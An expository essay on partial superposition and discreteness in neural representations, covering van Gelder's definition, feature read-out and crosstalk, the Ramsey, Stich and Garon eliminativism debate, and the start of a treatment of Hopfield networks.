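# Partial Superposition and Discreteness in Neural Representations

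## What it means to share resources and to stay distinct

A neural representation is a state of a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for something, such as a word, a place or a remembered fact. These representations usually share parts of the system, so one neuron helps represent many things and, in a network that learns, one connection helps store many things. Researchers call it superposition when the same resources carry several contents. The resources can be neurons, connections, or the dimensions of activity explained below. In partial superposition, the contents share only some of their resources or overlap to a measurable degree.

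People speak of losing one belief and keeping the rest, and engineers try to correct a single fact in a language model. Both presuppose that representations are distinct, so that we can tell them apart, read them out and change them one at a time. Whether representations can be distinct while sharing parts depends on what they share, how much they share and what "distinct" means.

### Units, weights and directions

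An artificial network consists of units, simple computing elements loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit has a level of activity, a number that changes with every input. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity drives the next and changes only through learning.

A network's activity vector lists the activity of each unit. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treated these vectors as the network's states, so the states of a network with n units lie in a space of n dimensions. A direction in that space is a set of proportions between the units' activities, for example "unit 1 is twice as active as unit 2, and all the others are inactive". How far the activity extends along a direction can represent how strongly something is present.

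Smolensky's illustration was NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to pronounce written English. NETtalk receives seven letters at a time through seven pools of units. Each letter has its own unit in each pool, so the input representation is local. Each output unit stands for a phonetic feature. The vowel in "we" switches on the units for front, tensed and high-frequency, but not those for back, stop and nasal. Other sounds are also front or tensed, so the same units help represent many sounds, and the output representation is distributed.

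Many contents can likewise share the same weights. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes a memory in which every item is a different pattern of activity over one group of units. The network stores an item by adjusting its connections so that the item's pattern becomes stable, which lets the network complete the pattern from a part of it. While an item is inactive, its pattern exists nowhere, and only its small contributions to many weights remain. Each of those weights also holds contributions from other items.

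### Van Gelder's account of superposition

By the end of the 1980s "distributed" had several meanings, and the philosopher Timothy van Gelder looked for the property underlying them. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), identified it as superposition, the representation of many contents over the same space. He returned to the idea in a 1991 chapter, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains the chapter's argument. By his definition, two concepts are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources may be a set of units that carries several patterns of activity, or a set of weights that encodes several associations.

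This is stricter than a common usage, on which a representation counts as distributed if it covers many units. Van Gelder called such representations extended. Extension has practical benefits, since a content that covers a hundred units will usually survive the loss of one. But if a system used a hundred units for "dog" and a different hundred for "cat", both representations would be extended without sharing any units. LibreTexts gives the example of the mental image. On some theories it covers a whole area of cortex, but it would be odd to call it distributed in the sense used in connectionism, which models the mind with networks of units.

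Van Gelder added that superposition comes in degrees, since a given resource may serve few, many or all of the contents. Any measure of the degree also depends on what one counts as a resource. For example, Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with two images appearing as two patterns in one module. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". An image and a sentence would then have no modules in common. Two images would share all their resources if one counts modules, but might share only a few if one counts active units.

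Van Gelder was confident that superposition captured nearly all the standard cases of distribution. LibreTexts grants that this definition may be correct but denies that it separates connectionist theories from the older symbolic ones. Symbolic theories often treat a concept as a set of features, so that "robin" and "canary" both include "has wings". These concepts are partly superposed by van Gelder's definition, yet the symbols in a feature list are fully discrete. Van Gelder later allowed, in the encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation*, that the essence of distribution might be some other property. That matters little for the question of distinctness, because the definition still gives "sharing" a clear sense, and the feature list shows that concepts can share features and stay distinct.

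### Measuring overlap, and undoing it

Suppose that representation A uses units 1, 2 and 3 and representation B uses units 3, 4 and 5. They share one of the five units used in total, or 20 percent, but that unit is a third of the units that A uses. The difference between the two figures illustrates van Gelder's point about counting.

A count of shared units ignores how active each unit is. The cosine between two activity vectors includes this information. It is the dot product of the vectors (the sum of their component-by-component products) divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are orthogonal. If A and B each drive their three units to an activity of 1, the cosine is 1/3. If both drive the shared unit to only 0.1 and keep their other units at 1, the cosine falls to about 0.005, though A and B still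 share one unit in five.

A small example shows how the cosine between two feature directions affects the read-out. In a network of two units, the activity is a point in a plane. This network represents two features, which are properties of the input. Feature 1 has the direction w₁ = (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction w₂ = (0.5, 0.87). Both directions have length 1 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5. If feature 1 is present with strength 3 and feature 2 with strength 2, the activity is 3w₁ + 2w₂ = (4, 1.73).

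The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activity with the feature's own direction. This gives 4 for feature 1 and 3.5 for feature 2, which are both too high because each includes half of the other feature's value (3 + 0.5 × 2 and 2 + 0.5 × 3). The excess is called interference, or crosstalk. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, splits any linear read-out into a signal, a crosstalk term and a residual for noise. The size of the crosstalk depends on how much the direction used for the reading overlaps with the directions that carry the other features.

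Both feature values can still be recovered from the read-outs, 4 and 3.5. The read-outs give two equations in two unknowns, and the matrix of cosines, with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), is invertible. Multiplying (4, 3.5) by the inverse, which has rows (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3), gives exactly (3, 2). The corrected read-out for feature 1 uses the direction (1, −0.58), which is orthogonal to w₂, so feature 2 does not affect it. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish a tied read-out, which must use the features' own directions, from one that can use different directions.

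The corrected read-out direction has a length of 1.15, so it magnifies random noise in the activity by that factor. At a cosine of 0.99, the factor would be about 7. Two representations that are perfectly separable without noise can therefore be hard to separate in a noisy brain.

A third direction in the same plane ends exact linear recovery altogether. Let feature 3 have the direction w₃ = (−0.5, 0.87), also of length 1. Then w₁ + w₃ = w₂, so features 1 and 3 together, each at strength 1, produce the very activity that feature 2 produces alone. No read-out of any kind can tell these two situations apart. More generally, two numbers cannot fix three values that vary freely. Smolensky put the limit in terms of units. Sums of patterns are sure to stay distinguishable if the patterns are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and n such patterns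 need at least n units. (Recovery can still succeed when features outnumber dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once.)

Shared parts can cause the same confusion even when there are plenty of units. Smolensky gives the example of the strings ax, bx, ay and by, where each string's pattern is the sum of a pattern for its first letter and a pattern for its second. The patterns for ax and by then have the same sum as those for ay and bx, whatever the letters' patterns are.

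Two features can also share all their neurons even though their directions don't overlap. If two features at right angles each have their own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features. When the features have strengths 3 and 2, the neurons have activities of 0.71 and 3.54, and neither activity alone gives the strength of either feature. Someone who recorded from single neurons would call both polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Yet the cosine between the features is still 0, so the dot product of the activities with each direction gives exactly 3 and 2.

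Shi and colleagues use this rotation to explain why they define superposition by the directions of features rather than by the responses of neurons. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction. It reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in the older language model GPT-2. Superposition may be why single neurons are so hard to describe. But a rotation would also make neurons respond to several features, so the figure alone does not show that those features overlap.

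### Three senses of discreteness

"Discreteness" refers to three different conditions, and a system can meet one but fail another. This division is specific to this report and is meant for comparing cases from separate literatures.

State discreteness means that a system settles into one of a set of separated states, with no stable states in between. The memory that Hinton and colleagues described is meant to work this way, since it stores each item as a stable pattern. In *Representing Aspects of Language*, Port and van Gelder (1991) raised the related question of whether anything between two basic tokens of a representational scheme also counts as a token. Linguists assume that it does not for phonemes, which differ by at least one phonetic feature, although the sounds of speech vary continuously.

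Separate readability means that each content can be recovered from the shared resources without being confused with the others. The two features with a cosine of 0.5 are separately readable with the corrected read-out, even though their strengths vary smoothly and the activity has no separated states to settle into. Conversely, a network can be in a definite, stable state that matches none of the items it stored. Hinton and colleagues point out that a pattern may be stable only because the weights store several earlier patterns together. They call such a pattern a confabulation, and the person remembering it may be unable to distinguish it from a genuine memory.

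Functional discreteness means that a representation can be gained, lost or causally active while the others stay as they are. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) rely on this sense when they argue that a certain kind of network leaves no room for discrete beliefs. Hinton and colleagues had already described how functional discreteness can fail. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also alters the effects of similar patterns, including the one for gorillas. The two patterns remain different, so one can still tell which animal the network represents, but the new fact about chimpanzees has spread to gorillas. Orthogonal patterns would prevent this, but they would also remove the automatic generalization that Hinton and colleagues counted among the main attractions of distributed representation.

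French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that the sudden loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new is a direct consequence of overlap between representations, and that less overlap means less forgetting. When features overlap, the method used to remove one also affects how well the other is preserved. In the two-feature example, removing everything that lies along w₁ from the activity eliminates feature 1, but a plain dot product then gives feature 2 as 1.5 when its true strength is 2. Subtracting 3w₁ instead also eliminates feature 1, and the same dot product gives 2. This second method leaves feature 2 intact, but it requires knowing how strong feature 1 was on that occasion.

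Port and van Gelder give good reasons to treat discreteness and superposition as separate properties rather than opposite ends of one line. They proposed six dimensions along which schemes of representation can vary, and they distinguished whether the tokens are discrete or continuous, whether a scheme combines its tokens by stringing them together or by superimposing them, and whether operations on the results are digital, meaning that they always succeed without ambiguity. For example, a memory can store all its items in one set of weights and still have sharply separated stable states, and two quantities can vary continuously even when each has its own unit.

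The dimensions affect one another. Port and van Gelder note that strict concatenation helps make symbol systems digital. Superposition, in turn, can erode distinctness. They also discuss Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, a network that packs a whole tree of symbols into one fixed group of units and can unpack it again. As the network superimposes more sequences, its states crowd together until operations on them become unreliable and different things end up in the same class.

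### Two uses of the word "superposition"

Connectionists usually used "superposing" to mean adding. Smolensky wrote that to represent two propositions as both holding, one adds their patterns of activity. Recent papers still use the word this way. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies it to concept representations that combine additively, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives an example from images, in which the representation of an elephant plus that of a pink ball is close to the representation of a picture with both.

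Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, mostly use "superposition" more narrowly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) uses it to mean that a layer of dimension n may linearly represent many more than n features, and treats this as one subtype of distributed representation, whereas van Gelder considered superposition the essence of all distributed representation.

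Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) traces part of the confusion to two different strategies, composition and superposition. It borrows examples from Thorpe (1989) in which binary neurons represent coloured shapes. A local code has one neuron for every pair, such as green square. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square switches on two neurons. A dense code gives every coloured shape an arbitrary pattern, so four neurons can represent sixteen objects. Of these three, Olah counts only the dense code as maximal superposition. Thorpe's fourth code mixes the two strategies. Neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes share neurons with other shapes.

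The two strategies compete for the same activity patterns. A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so m neurons can represent at most m features. If the features never occur together, each pattern can represent a different one, so m neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ. But a linear read-out cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes from this dense code, even though the pattern fully determines which object is present.

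Whether a code contains superposition also depends on what we take it to represent. In the compositional code, a green square and a green circle share the neuron for green, so the two objects are partly superposed in van Gelder's sense. The code has no superposition in Olah's sense, because the features are colours and shapes, and each has its own neuron.

Shi and colleagues use a formal definition from Prieto and colleagues that also requires superposed features to be readable. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other in the set, and if a single decoder (any procedure that computes the feature values from the activity) recovers all of them to within a stated tolerance. The pair with a cosine of 0.5 meets this definition, though it has no more features than dimensions. Van Gelder's definition, as LibreTexts reports it, has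 no recovery requirement, so contents can be superposed whether or not they are separately readable.

Both clauses take the feature directions as given, but in a trained network an analyst has to estimate them from the activity. The directions are identifiable if the data allow only one decomposition into features, up to trivial changes of order, sign and scale, so that independent analyses should agree. Shi and colleagues treat identifiability and readability as separate claims, because feature values can be decodable even when the directions behind them are unidentifiable.

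Suppose the strengths of the two rotated features vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who already knows the two directions can read both strengths exactly. But the recorded activities form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so the neuron axes fit the data as well as the true directions do. If each feature is usually absent, most of the points instead fall on two lines through the origin, and an analyst can find the directions from those lines.

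## Sixteen propositions in one small network: Ramsey, Stich and Garon

The philosophical dispute over functional discreteness centres on a network of 21 units. Ramsey, Stich and Garon built it for *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) to show how a system can store many propositions without a separate state for any of them. They argued that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs. They describe the network in enough detail for a reader to work out how much the propositions share and whether any of them could change alone.

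### Network A and Network B

Network A classifies simple sentences as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units, and one output unit. Every input unit feeds into every hidden unit, and every hidden unit feeds into the output unit. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false".

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on sixteen propositions. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". They used backpropagation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes as repeatedly comparing the network's output with the desired output and slightly adjusting all the weights after each comparison. Training stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two propositions that were not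 in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

The network has 64 weights from the input units to the hidden units and four from the hidden units to the output unit. The four hidden units and the output unit each also have a bias, a learned number added to the unit's input. These 73 numbers hold everything the network has learned.

The first eight input units represent the animal and the last eight represent the property. The code for dogs uses units 1, 2, 7 and 8, the code for cats uses units 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the code for fish uses units 1 to 4. Any two animals share two of their four units, so their codes have a cosine of 0.5. Among the properties, fins use units 13 and 14, gills use 15 and 16, and fur uses all four, so the code for fur is the sum of the codes for fins and gills.

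An input unit that is off contributes nothing, so each answer depends on only some of the weights. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units and so uses their 32 weights to the hidden units, plus the four output weights and five biases that every answer uses, for a total of 41 parameters. "Fish have scales" uses 33. The two propositions share 17 of the 57 parameters they use between them, or 30 percent, while "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" share 33 of 49, or 67 percent. Sharing therefore comes in degrees here, as van Gelder said it does in general, although every proposition passes through the same four hidden units.

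The network needs its hidden units to combine the animal with the property. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have fins" are true, while "Dogs have fins" and "Fish have legs" are false, yet the two pairs contain the same words. If each word added a fixed amount to the output unit's input, both pairs would have the same total, but the true pair needs a higher one. All sixteen propositions also fit a simple rule: dogs and cats have fur, paws, fleas and legs; fish have scales, fins and gills; and neither group has the other's properties. The correct answers about cats' legs and scales follow the same rule, so the network may have learned something more general than sixteen separate facts.

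Network B has the same design. Ramsey and colleagues trained it in the same way on the sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond to the extra proposition.

### From the networks to the denial of beliefs

Eliminativism about some kind of thing is the claim that it does not exist. Chemists, for example, are eliminativists about phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were once thought to release. Ramsey and colleagues treat everyday psychology as a theory that explains what people do by their beliefs and desires. They expect science to improve on it, but they point out that replacing a theory does not always show that the things it described do not exist. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets without denying that they exist. An argument for eliminating beliefs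 therefore has to show that nothing in the new theory is similar enough to a belief to count as one. They admit that no general test decides this and that it is a judgment call.

According to Ramsey, Stich and Garon, everyday psychology requires beliefs to have propositional modularity, which means that beliefs and similar states are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help cause other such states and behaviour. Their evidence for discreteness is that it makes sense to speak of gaining or losing a single belief. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Someone who had never heard of cars or refrigerators could not have this belief, but a person with that background knowledge can gain or lose it on its own.

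Ramsey, Stich and Garon illustrate causal discreteness with Inspector Clouseau. The butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would support the conclusion. In everyday psychology, we assume that there is usually a fact about which one he used, so his long-held belief about the hotel may have played no part in this inference.

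In older models of memory, such as the semantic networks that Collins and Quillian developed, each proposition is a node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the rest, and can check whether a particular search activated it. Ramsey and colleagues argue that neither is possible in Network A, because each weight helps to encode many propositions and the information about each proposition is spread over many weights. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped to cause an answer.

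Ramsey, Stich and Garon also argue from scientific laws. A predicate is projectable if it is fit for use in law-like generalizations. Psychologists who test semantic networks assume, for example, that people who are told that the policeman arrested the hippie will probably remember it, and so they treat everyone who remembers it as a natural group. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would any number of networks trained on slightly different lists. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. A connectionist would therefore have no reason to treat "believes that dogs have fur" as a scientific category.

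The comparison of A with B is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The four hidden units, with their weights, can be put in any of 24 orders without changing the network's outputs. Two networks can therefore differ in nearly every listed weight and still be the same network with its hidden units relabelled. The comparison also doesn't show how much a trained network must change to learn one more proposition, because B learned all seventeen together. Clark (1993), in *Superpositional connectionism*, argued that the effects of superposed storage appear mainly during learning and when a network later trains on something new. A more direct experiment would teach "Fish have eggs" to the trained Network A and record any changes in its other answers.

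Ramsey and colleagues defend a conditional thesis, that if the right theory of human memory is a connectionist model of a certain sort, then there are no beliefs. The model must store information in a widely distributed way, have hidden units with no natural interpretation as symbols, and be a rival to other psychological theories rather than a description of how the brain implements them. Ramsey and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether such models would succeed. They expected that people who find it absurd to deny that beliefs exist would use the same conditional as an argument against connectionism.

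Some critics considered Network A hopeless as a model of memory. Some doubted that such networks could store thousands of propositions. Others noted that we can tell Henry where the keys are and he will remember it, with nothing like the retraining that a network needs. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their thesis is a conditional, and a conditional with a false first part is true, so the thesis would hold even if the models failed. The logic is correct, but the argument threatens everyday psychology only if something like Network A could store human memories.

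### Looking for a hidden discrete code

Other critics accepted the network as a model but proposed that its propositions were discrete. One version of this objection compares the network to a computer that stores a text. The parts of a sentence may be scattered across memory addresses, and a list of what every address contains would not make the sentence easy to find. Someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence without changing the others. A trained network might likewise have a discrete code that casual inspection misses.

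Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling out a hidden code, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their position. They argued that critics must show that such a code is likely, not just possible. Their concession matters more than anything else in their replies, because it makes a central premise depend on what an analysis of trained networks would find. They had looked at the weights and seen no separate parts, but this is weak evidence against a code that is by hypothesis hard to see.

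The published input codes already show that one proposition can be added or removed without changing the network's answers to the others. The code for eggs uses units 9 and 10, which are off in the other sixteen propositions, so changing only the four weights from unit 9 to the hidden units of the finished Network A will not affect those sixteen answers. With the right values for these weights, "Fish have eggs" will produce exactly the same hidden activity as "Dogs have fur", and the output will be above 0.9. Restoring the old weights removes the new proposition.

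This case is unusually easy. Each of the sixteen original propositions uses only input units that other propositions also use, so none has weights of its own. The new weights belong to the word "eggs" as much as to the proposition about fish, and they would also affect the network's response to "Dogs have eggs". Still, the case shows that a proposition can share most of the numbers it uses (29 of 37) and be gained or lost separately, and that the differences between A and B do not measure the smallest change that would add a proposition.

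Linear algebra can help show whether one proposition's output can change without affecting the others. For "Dogs have fur", one can calculate how much the output would rise if each of the 73 numbers were increased slightly and separately. This gives a list of 73 sensitivities, and every other proposition has its own list. If the list for "Dogs have fur" is not a weighted sum of the other fifteen, some combination of small changes alters that output and, to a first approximation, leaves the others unchanged. The corrected read-out of two overlapping features relies on the same reasoning. Ramsey and colleagues did not report such a calculation, and a change large enough to reverse an answer might disturb the others anyway. Researchers have since tried to change single facts in the weights of much larger networks.

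Another proposal placed the discrete states in the activity of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own set of four values, a point in a four-dimensional space, and the critics suggested that this point is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last even when people aren't thinking about them. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a hidden pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition. A person also has a great many beliefs at once, whereas the network can have only one hidden pattern at a time.

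The objection is sound against anyone who identifies all beliefs with activity. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, questions whether one account has to cover both background beliefs and those active in a particular episode. Background beliefs could depend on the connection strengths and active beliefs on the hidden activity. She adds that rival theories, which hold that people store beliefs as sentences in an inner language, face a similar difficulty. People cannot store a separate sentence for everything they believe, so supporters of these theories treat many background beliefs as dispositions, but have not explained how such a disposition comes to play a part in reasoning.

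The remaining proposal identifies a lasting belief with a disposition. Sugar is soluble even when there is no water nearby, and Network A is disposed to produce a certain hidden pattern when given "Dogs have fur" even while it is processing something else. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions endure but deny that they are separate causes. While the network responds to one proposition, it also has dispositions to respond to others, and they see no obvious way to interpret the claim that one of those other dispositions did or did not contribute. If so, we could not separate the causal contributions of Clouseau's two beliefs.

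The egg example shows that one disposition can be added or removed on its own. This answers the half of the objection about gaining and losing beliefs, but leaves open the question of which belief was active. Network A is poorly suited to settling that question because it takes one proposition at a time and outputs one number, never drawing a conclusion from two stored beliefs.

The network comes closest to inference in its answer to "Cats have legs". To test whether this answer depended on "Dogs have legs", one could train the network again without that proposition. If the answer changed, the proposition had made a difference during training. But the experiment would not show whether a stored representation of "Dogs have legs" became active when the network gave its answer, which is the kind of fact the Clouseau example requires.

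### Causes without separate parts

Egan found the argument's weak point in its step from structure to causation. She reconstructs the argument as follows. The network has no discrete parts that represent individual propositions, so no representation of a particular proposition can play a causal role in its computation. Everyday psychology requires particular beliefs to play causal roles. So if the best models of the mind are networks of this kind, everyday psychology is false.

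Egan accepts the premise about structure but denies that the claim about causes follows. It would follow only if a representation had to be a discrete, identifiable part to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that. Other writers on distributed representations treat them as causes.

She supports the point with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a discrete item with a distinct role, and say that it causes the disease. The molecules that make it up may be an arbitrary collection with no discrete role in biochemical laws, but nobody concludes from this that the gene has no effects. In the same way, beliefs could be discrete causes in psychology even if the structures that realize them had no discrete role in connectionist theory.

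The analogy shows that discreteness at one level does not require discreteness at the level below, but it does not show that Network A has discrete beliefs at any level. Geneticists can compare people with and without the gene and find a difference that explains the disease. A defender of beliefs needs a similar contrast, such as one between a Clouseau who reasons from the hotel and one who reasons from the train. The difference need not be in one place, but if there were none, it would be hard to see what could make one explanation right and the other wrong.

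Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, took the argument to depend on the idea that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. They offered an actual network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which a single representation can be added or deleted, even though that representation is distributed.

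In a counterexample, the representations that act separately must also be the ones that share their units and connections. A network with a few private connections for each proposition would act discretely, but only because those connections were not shared. The dispute over the model was about whether its causally discrete features were truly distributed. The eight private weights for eggs raise the same difficulty on a small scale. They can be idle while the rest of the network works, but they are the only part of the proposition's storage that is not shared with other propositions.

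Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, suggested how a network might distinguish active from idle beliefs. A representation is operative when the features of the connections that encode it are activated, and passive otherwise. Corbí expected this often to be a matter of degree. The proposal fits the input layer of Network A well, since "Fish have scales" doesn't use the weights from units 7 and 8, which are switched on only for dogs, or those from the four fur units. But those weights belong to words, and the same fur weights serve both dogs and cats. Applying the distinction to whole propositions requires knowing which features of the connections encode which proposition. Corbí assumes these features can be identified, which Ramsey and colleagues deny.

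### How much discreteness common sense requires

Other critics focus on everyday psychology rather than the network, and question whether it requires discrete parts. Corbí grants that it makes sense to say that one belief caused an action and another did not. But a belief explains an action only against a large background of skills, desires and other beliefs, and if that background changed significantly, the belief's content and effects would change too. He concludes that everyday beliefs are discrete only to a degree. Egan has a similar reservation about forgetting. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also loses the separate beliefs that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone.

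These points make it unreasonable to require that beliefs be lost exactly one at a time. People may be similar to a network in which learning one fact slightly changes a few related beliefs. The points weaken the Clouseau example less, because two beliefs can share a background even when only one of them was used in an inference.

Egan goes further and defends what she calls a minimalist account. On this account, everyday psychology includes the claim that beliefs and desires have meanings and are internal causes of behaviour, but nothing about what realizes them. She draws partly on developmental psychology. By about six, children are proficient at explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, and nothing suggests that they have opinions about how such states are built. Everyday psychology could still turn out false, for example if most apparent people were robots that Martians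 steered by remote control, because their behaviour would not come from beliefs of their own. But discoveries about distributed storage would not refute it.

The evidence about children shows that people can attribute beliefs without a theory of mechanisms, but not that the practice is compatible with every mechanism. A child who says that Anna looked in the drawer because she thought the toy was there makes a causal claim, which could be false even if the child has never considered what would make it true. Egan insists that beliefs are causes, so she needs some internal difference between an active belief and an idle one. This requirement on the network is much weaker than the one her argument removes, that each belief have its own separate part.

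In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan poses a dilemma by distinguishing two readings of propositional modularity. On the weak reading, it says only that some mechanism makes beliefs discrete, meaningful and causal. Everyday psychology may well assume that, but the assumption is too minimal for connectionism to refute. On the strong reading, the mechanism must also be modular. Connectionism could refute that, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that everyday psychology is committed to it. He considers introspection as possible evidence, but reports that his own spontaneous thinking seems to be a loose stream of half-formed associations. If such impressions counted, he says, connectionism would win easily.

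The dilemma is persuasive about parts, but it overlooks a middle position, that the mechanism need not consist of separate pieces but must still allow one belief to act while another is idle. Ramsey and colleagues could base their argument on that position. They would then need to show that distributed networks cannot meet this requirement, not just that the networks have no visible parts.

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to avoid the causal requirement in his book *Associative Engines*. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark follows Daniel Dennett, who holds that a thing has beliefs, whatever is inside it, if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Clark accepts that beliefs therefore need not be straightforward causes. Van Gelder, in *Connectionism and the mind-body problem*, also objects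 that the argument assumes beliefs are discrete inner causes.

Egan thinks replies of this kind revise ordinary practice, in which "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" looks like the same sort of explanation as "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". Clark's position also has trouble with strange cases, such as a robot that looks up every response in an enormous table. To exclude such cases, he adds that a creature with concepts must be able to judge that it has misapplied one, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving it. Stich answers that his cat could not meet the first condition, but that many in his family would still insist it has beliefs.

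Stich also argues that philosophers on every side, including him in his earlier paper, had made claims about what ordinary people think beliefs are without empirical evidence. He points out that when psychologists studied people's everyday ideas about how objects move, the details surprised them, and he calls for serious empirical work on people's ideas about belief. He also doubts whether the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them. So by 1994 Stich regarded the argument's premise about common sense as unproven.

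### Davies on a shared causal state

Martin Davies reached a similar conclusion about connectionism by requiring that some states be shared, in an argument that Egan sets out. Someone who understands what a bachelor is will infer from "Oscar is a bachelor" that Oscar is unmarried, and will draw the same conclusion about Elmer from "Elmer is a bachelor". Davies holds that both inferences come from one capacity, mastery of the concept, and that this requires a common cause inside the thinker. He uses the term causal systematicity for cases where a single mechanism explains all the transitions that fit a pattern. The mechanism must carry out the transitions that the pattern describes, not merely be involved at some stage of each one.

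Davies's work on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge of a rule that the knower may be unable to state, relies on the same idea. A system can behave in a way that fits a rule without knowing the rule tacitly, because it could have learned each case separately. For tacit knowledge, its answers must depend on a common state. A list of sixteen memorized answers and a mechanism that sorts animals and properties into kinds could agree on all sixteen propositions in Network A's training set, but only the mechanism would amount to tacit knowledge of the rule.

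Davies argued that distributed networks usually fail this condition. Smolensky had described a network in which the pattern for coffee differs depending on whether the coffee is in a cup, in a jar or with sugar. The patterns are similar, but no single pattern is present in all of them, so nothing in the network is the common cause of every inference about coffee. Davies concluded that if human minds worked like this, we would not be thinkers in the ordinary sense. Egan replies that everyday psychology has no account of what it is to master a concept, and that Davies has taken his from the theory of an inner language. The requirement of one identical state may also be too strict. If all the coffee patterns had a large component along one direction, and later processing used that component, the direction could be a common cause even though the full patterns differed.

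Davies's condition shows that sharing and discreteness can support each other. In an inner language, the sentences for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have legs" can be stored or erased separately, but both contain the symbol for dogs. The two beliefs therefore partly overlap, and the shared symbol makes the thinker systematic by letting them use the same concept in both.

In Network A, a shared state of this kind would be a component of the hidden activity that is high for dogs and cats, low for fish, and used in every answer. The rule behind the training set and the correct answers about cats make such a component plausible, but Ramsey and colleagues did not report looking for one. An experimenter could look for it by altering one direction of the hidden activity and recording which answers changed. If the answers about dogs and cats all became wrong together while those about fish stayed correct,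 the network would have a discrete state for a kind of animal. Many propositions would share that state, so the result would not show whether the network could lose "Dogs have fur" without losing "Cats have paws".

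## Many memories in one set of connections: the Hopfield network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not say how much each proposition contributed to each weight in Network A. In the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, each memory adds an exactly known amount to every connection. Although the memories share all the connections, recall usually ends in a single memory, and simple statistics show when recall will fail.

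### Storing patterns and recalling them

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a content-addressable memory, which retrieves a whole item from a part of it. For example, it should retrieve a journal reference from one author's name and the year, even if the name is misspelt.

The network has N units, and each connects to all the others. In the version that most later work uses, every unit has the value +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of N such values. Let xᵢ(m) be the value of unit i in memory m. To store P memories, one sets the weight between units i and j to

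wᵢⱼ = [xᵢ(1)xⱼ(1) + xᵢ(2)xⱼ(2) + … + xᵢ(P)xⱼ(P)] / N

and gives no unit a connection to itself. A memory therefore adds 1/N to a weight if the two units have the same value in its pattern, and subtracts 1/N if they differ. The table of all the products xᵢxⱼ for one pattern is the pattern's outer product with itself, so the weight matrix is a sum of outer products, one for each memory.

During recall, the units update one at a time in random order. Each unit adds up the values of the other units, each multiplied by the connecting weight. It then becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

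Suppose a network of eight units stores two memories. In memory A, the first four units are +1 and the last four are −1. In memory B, units 1, 2, 5 and 6 are +1 and the others are −1. Each memory adds 1/8 to the weight between units 1 and 2, making it 0.25. For units 1 and 3, A adds 1/8 and B subtracts 1/8, so the weight is 0 even though both memories contributed to it.

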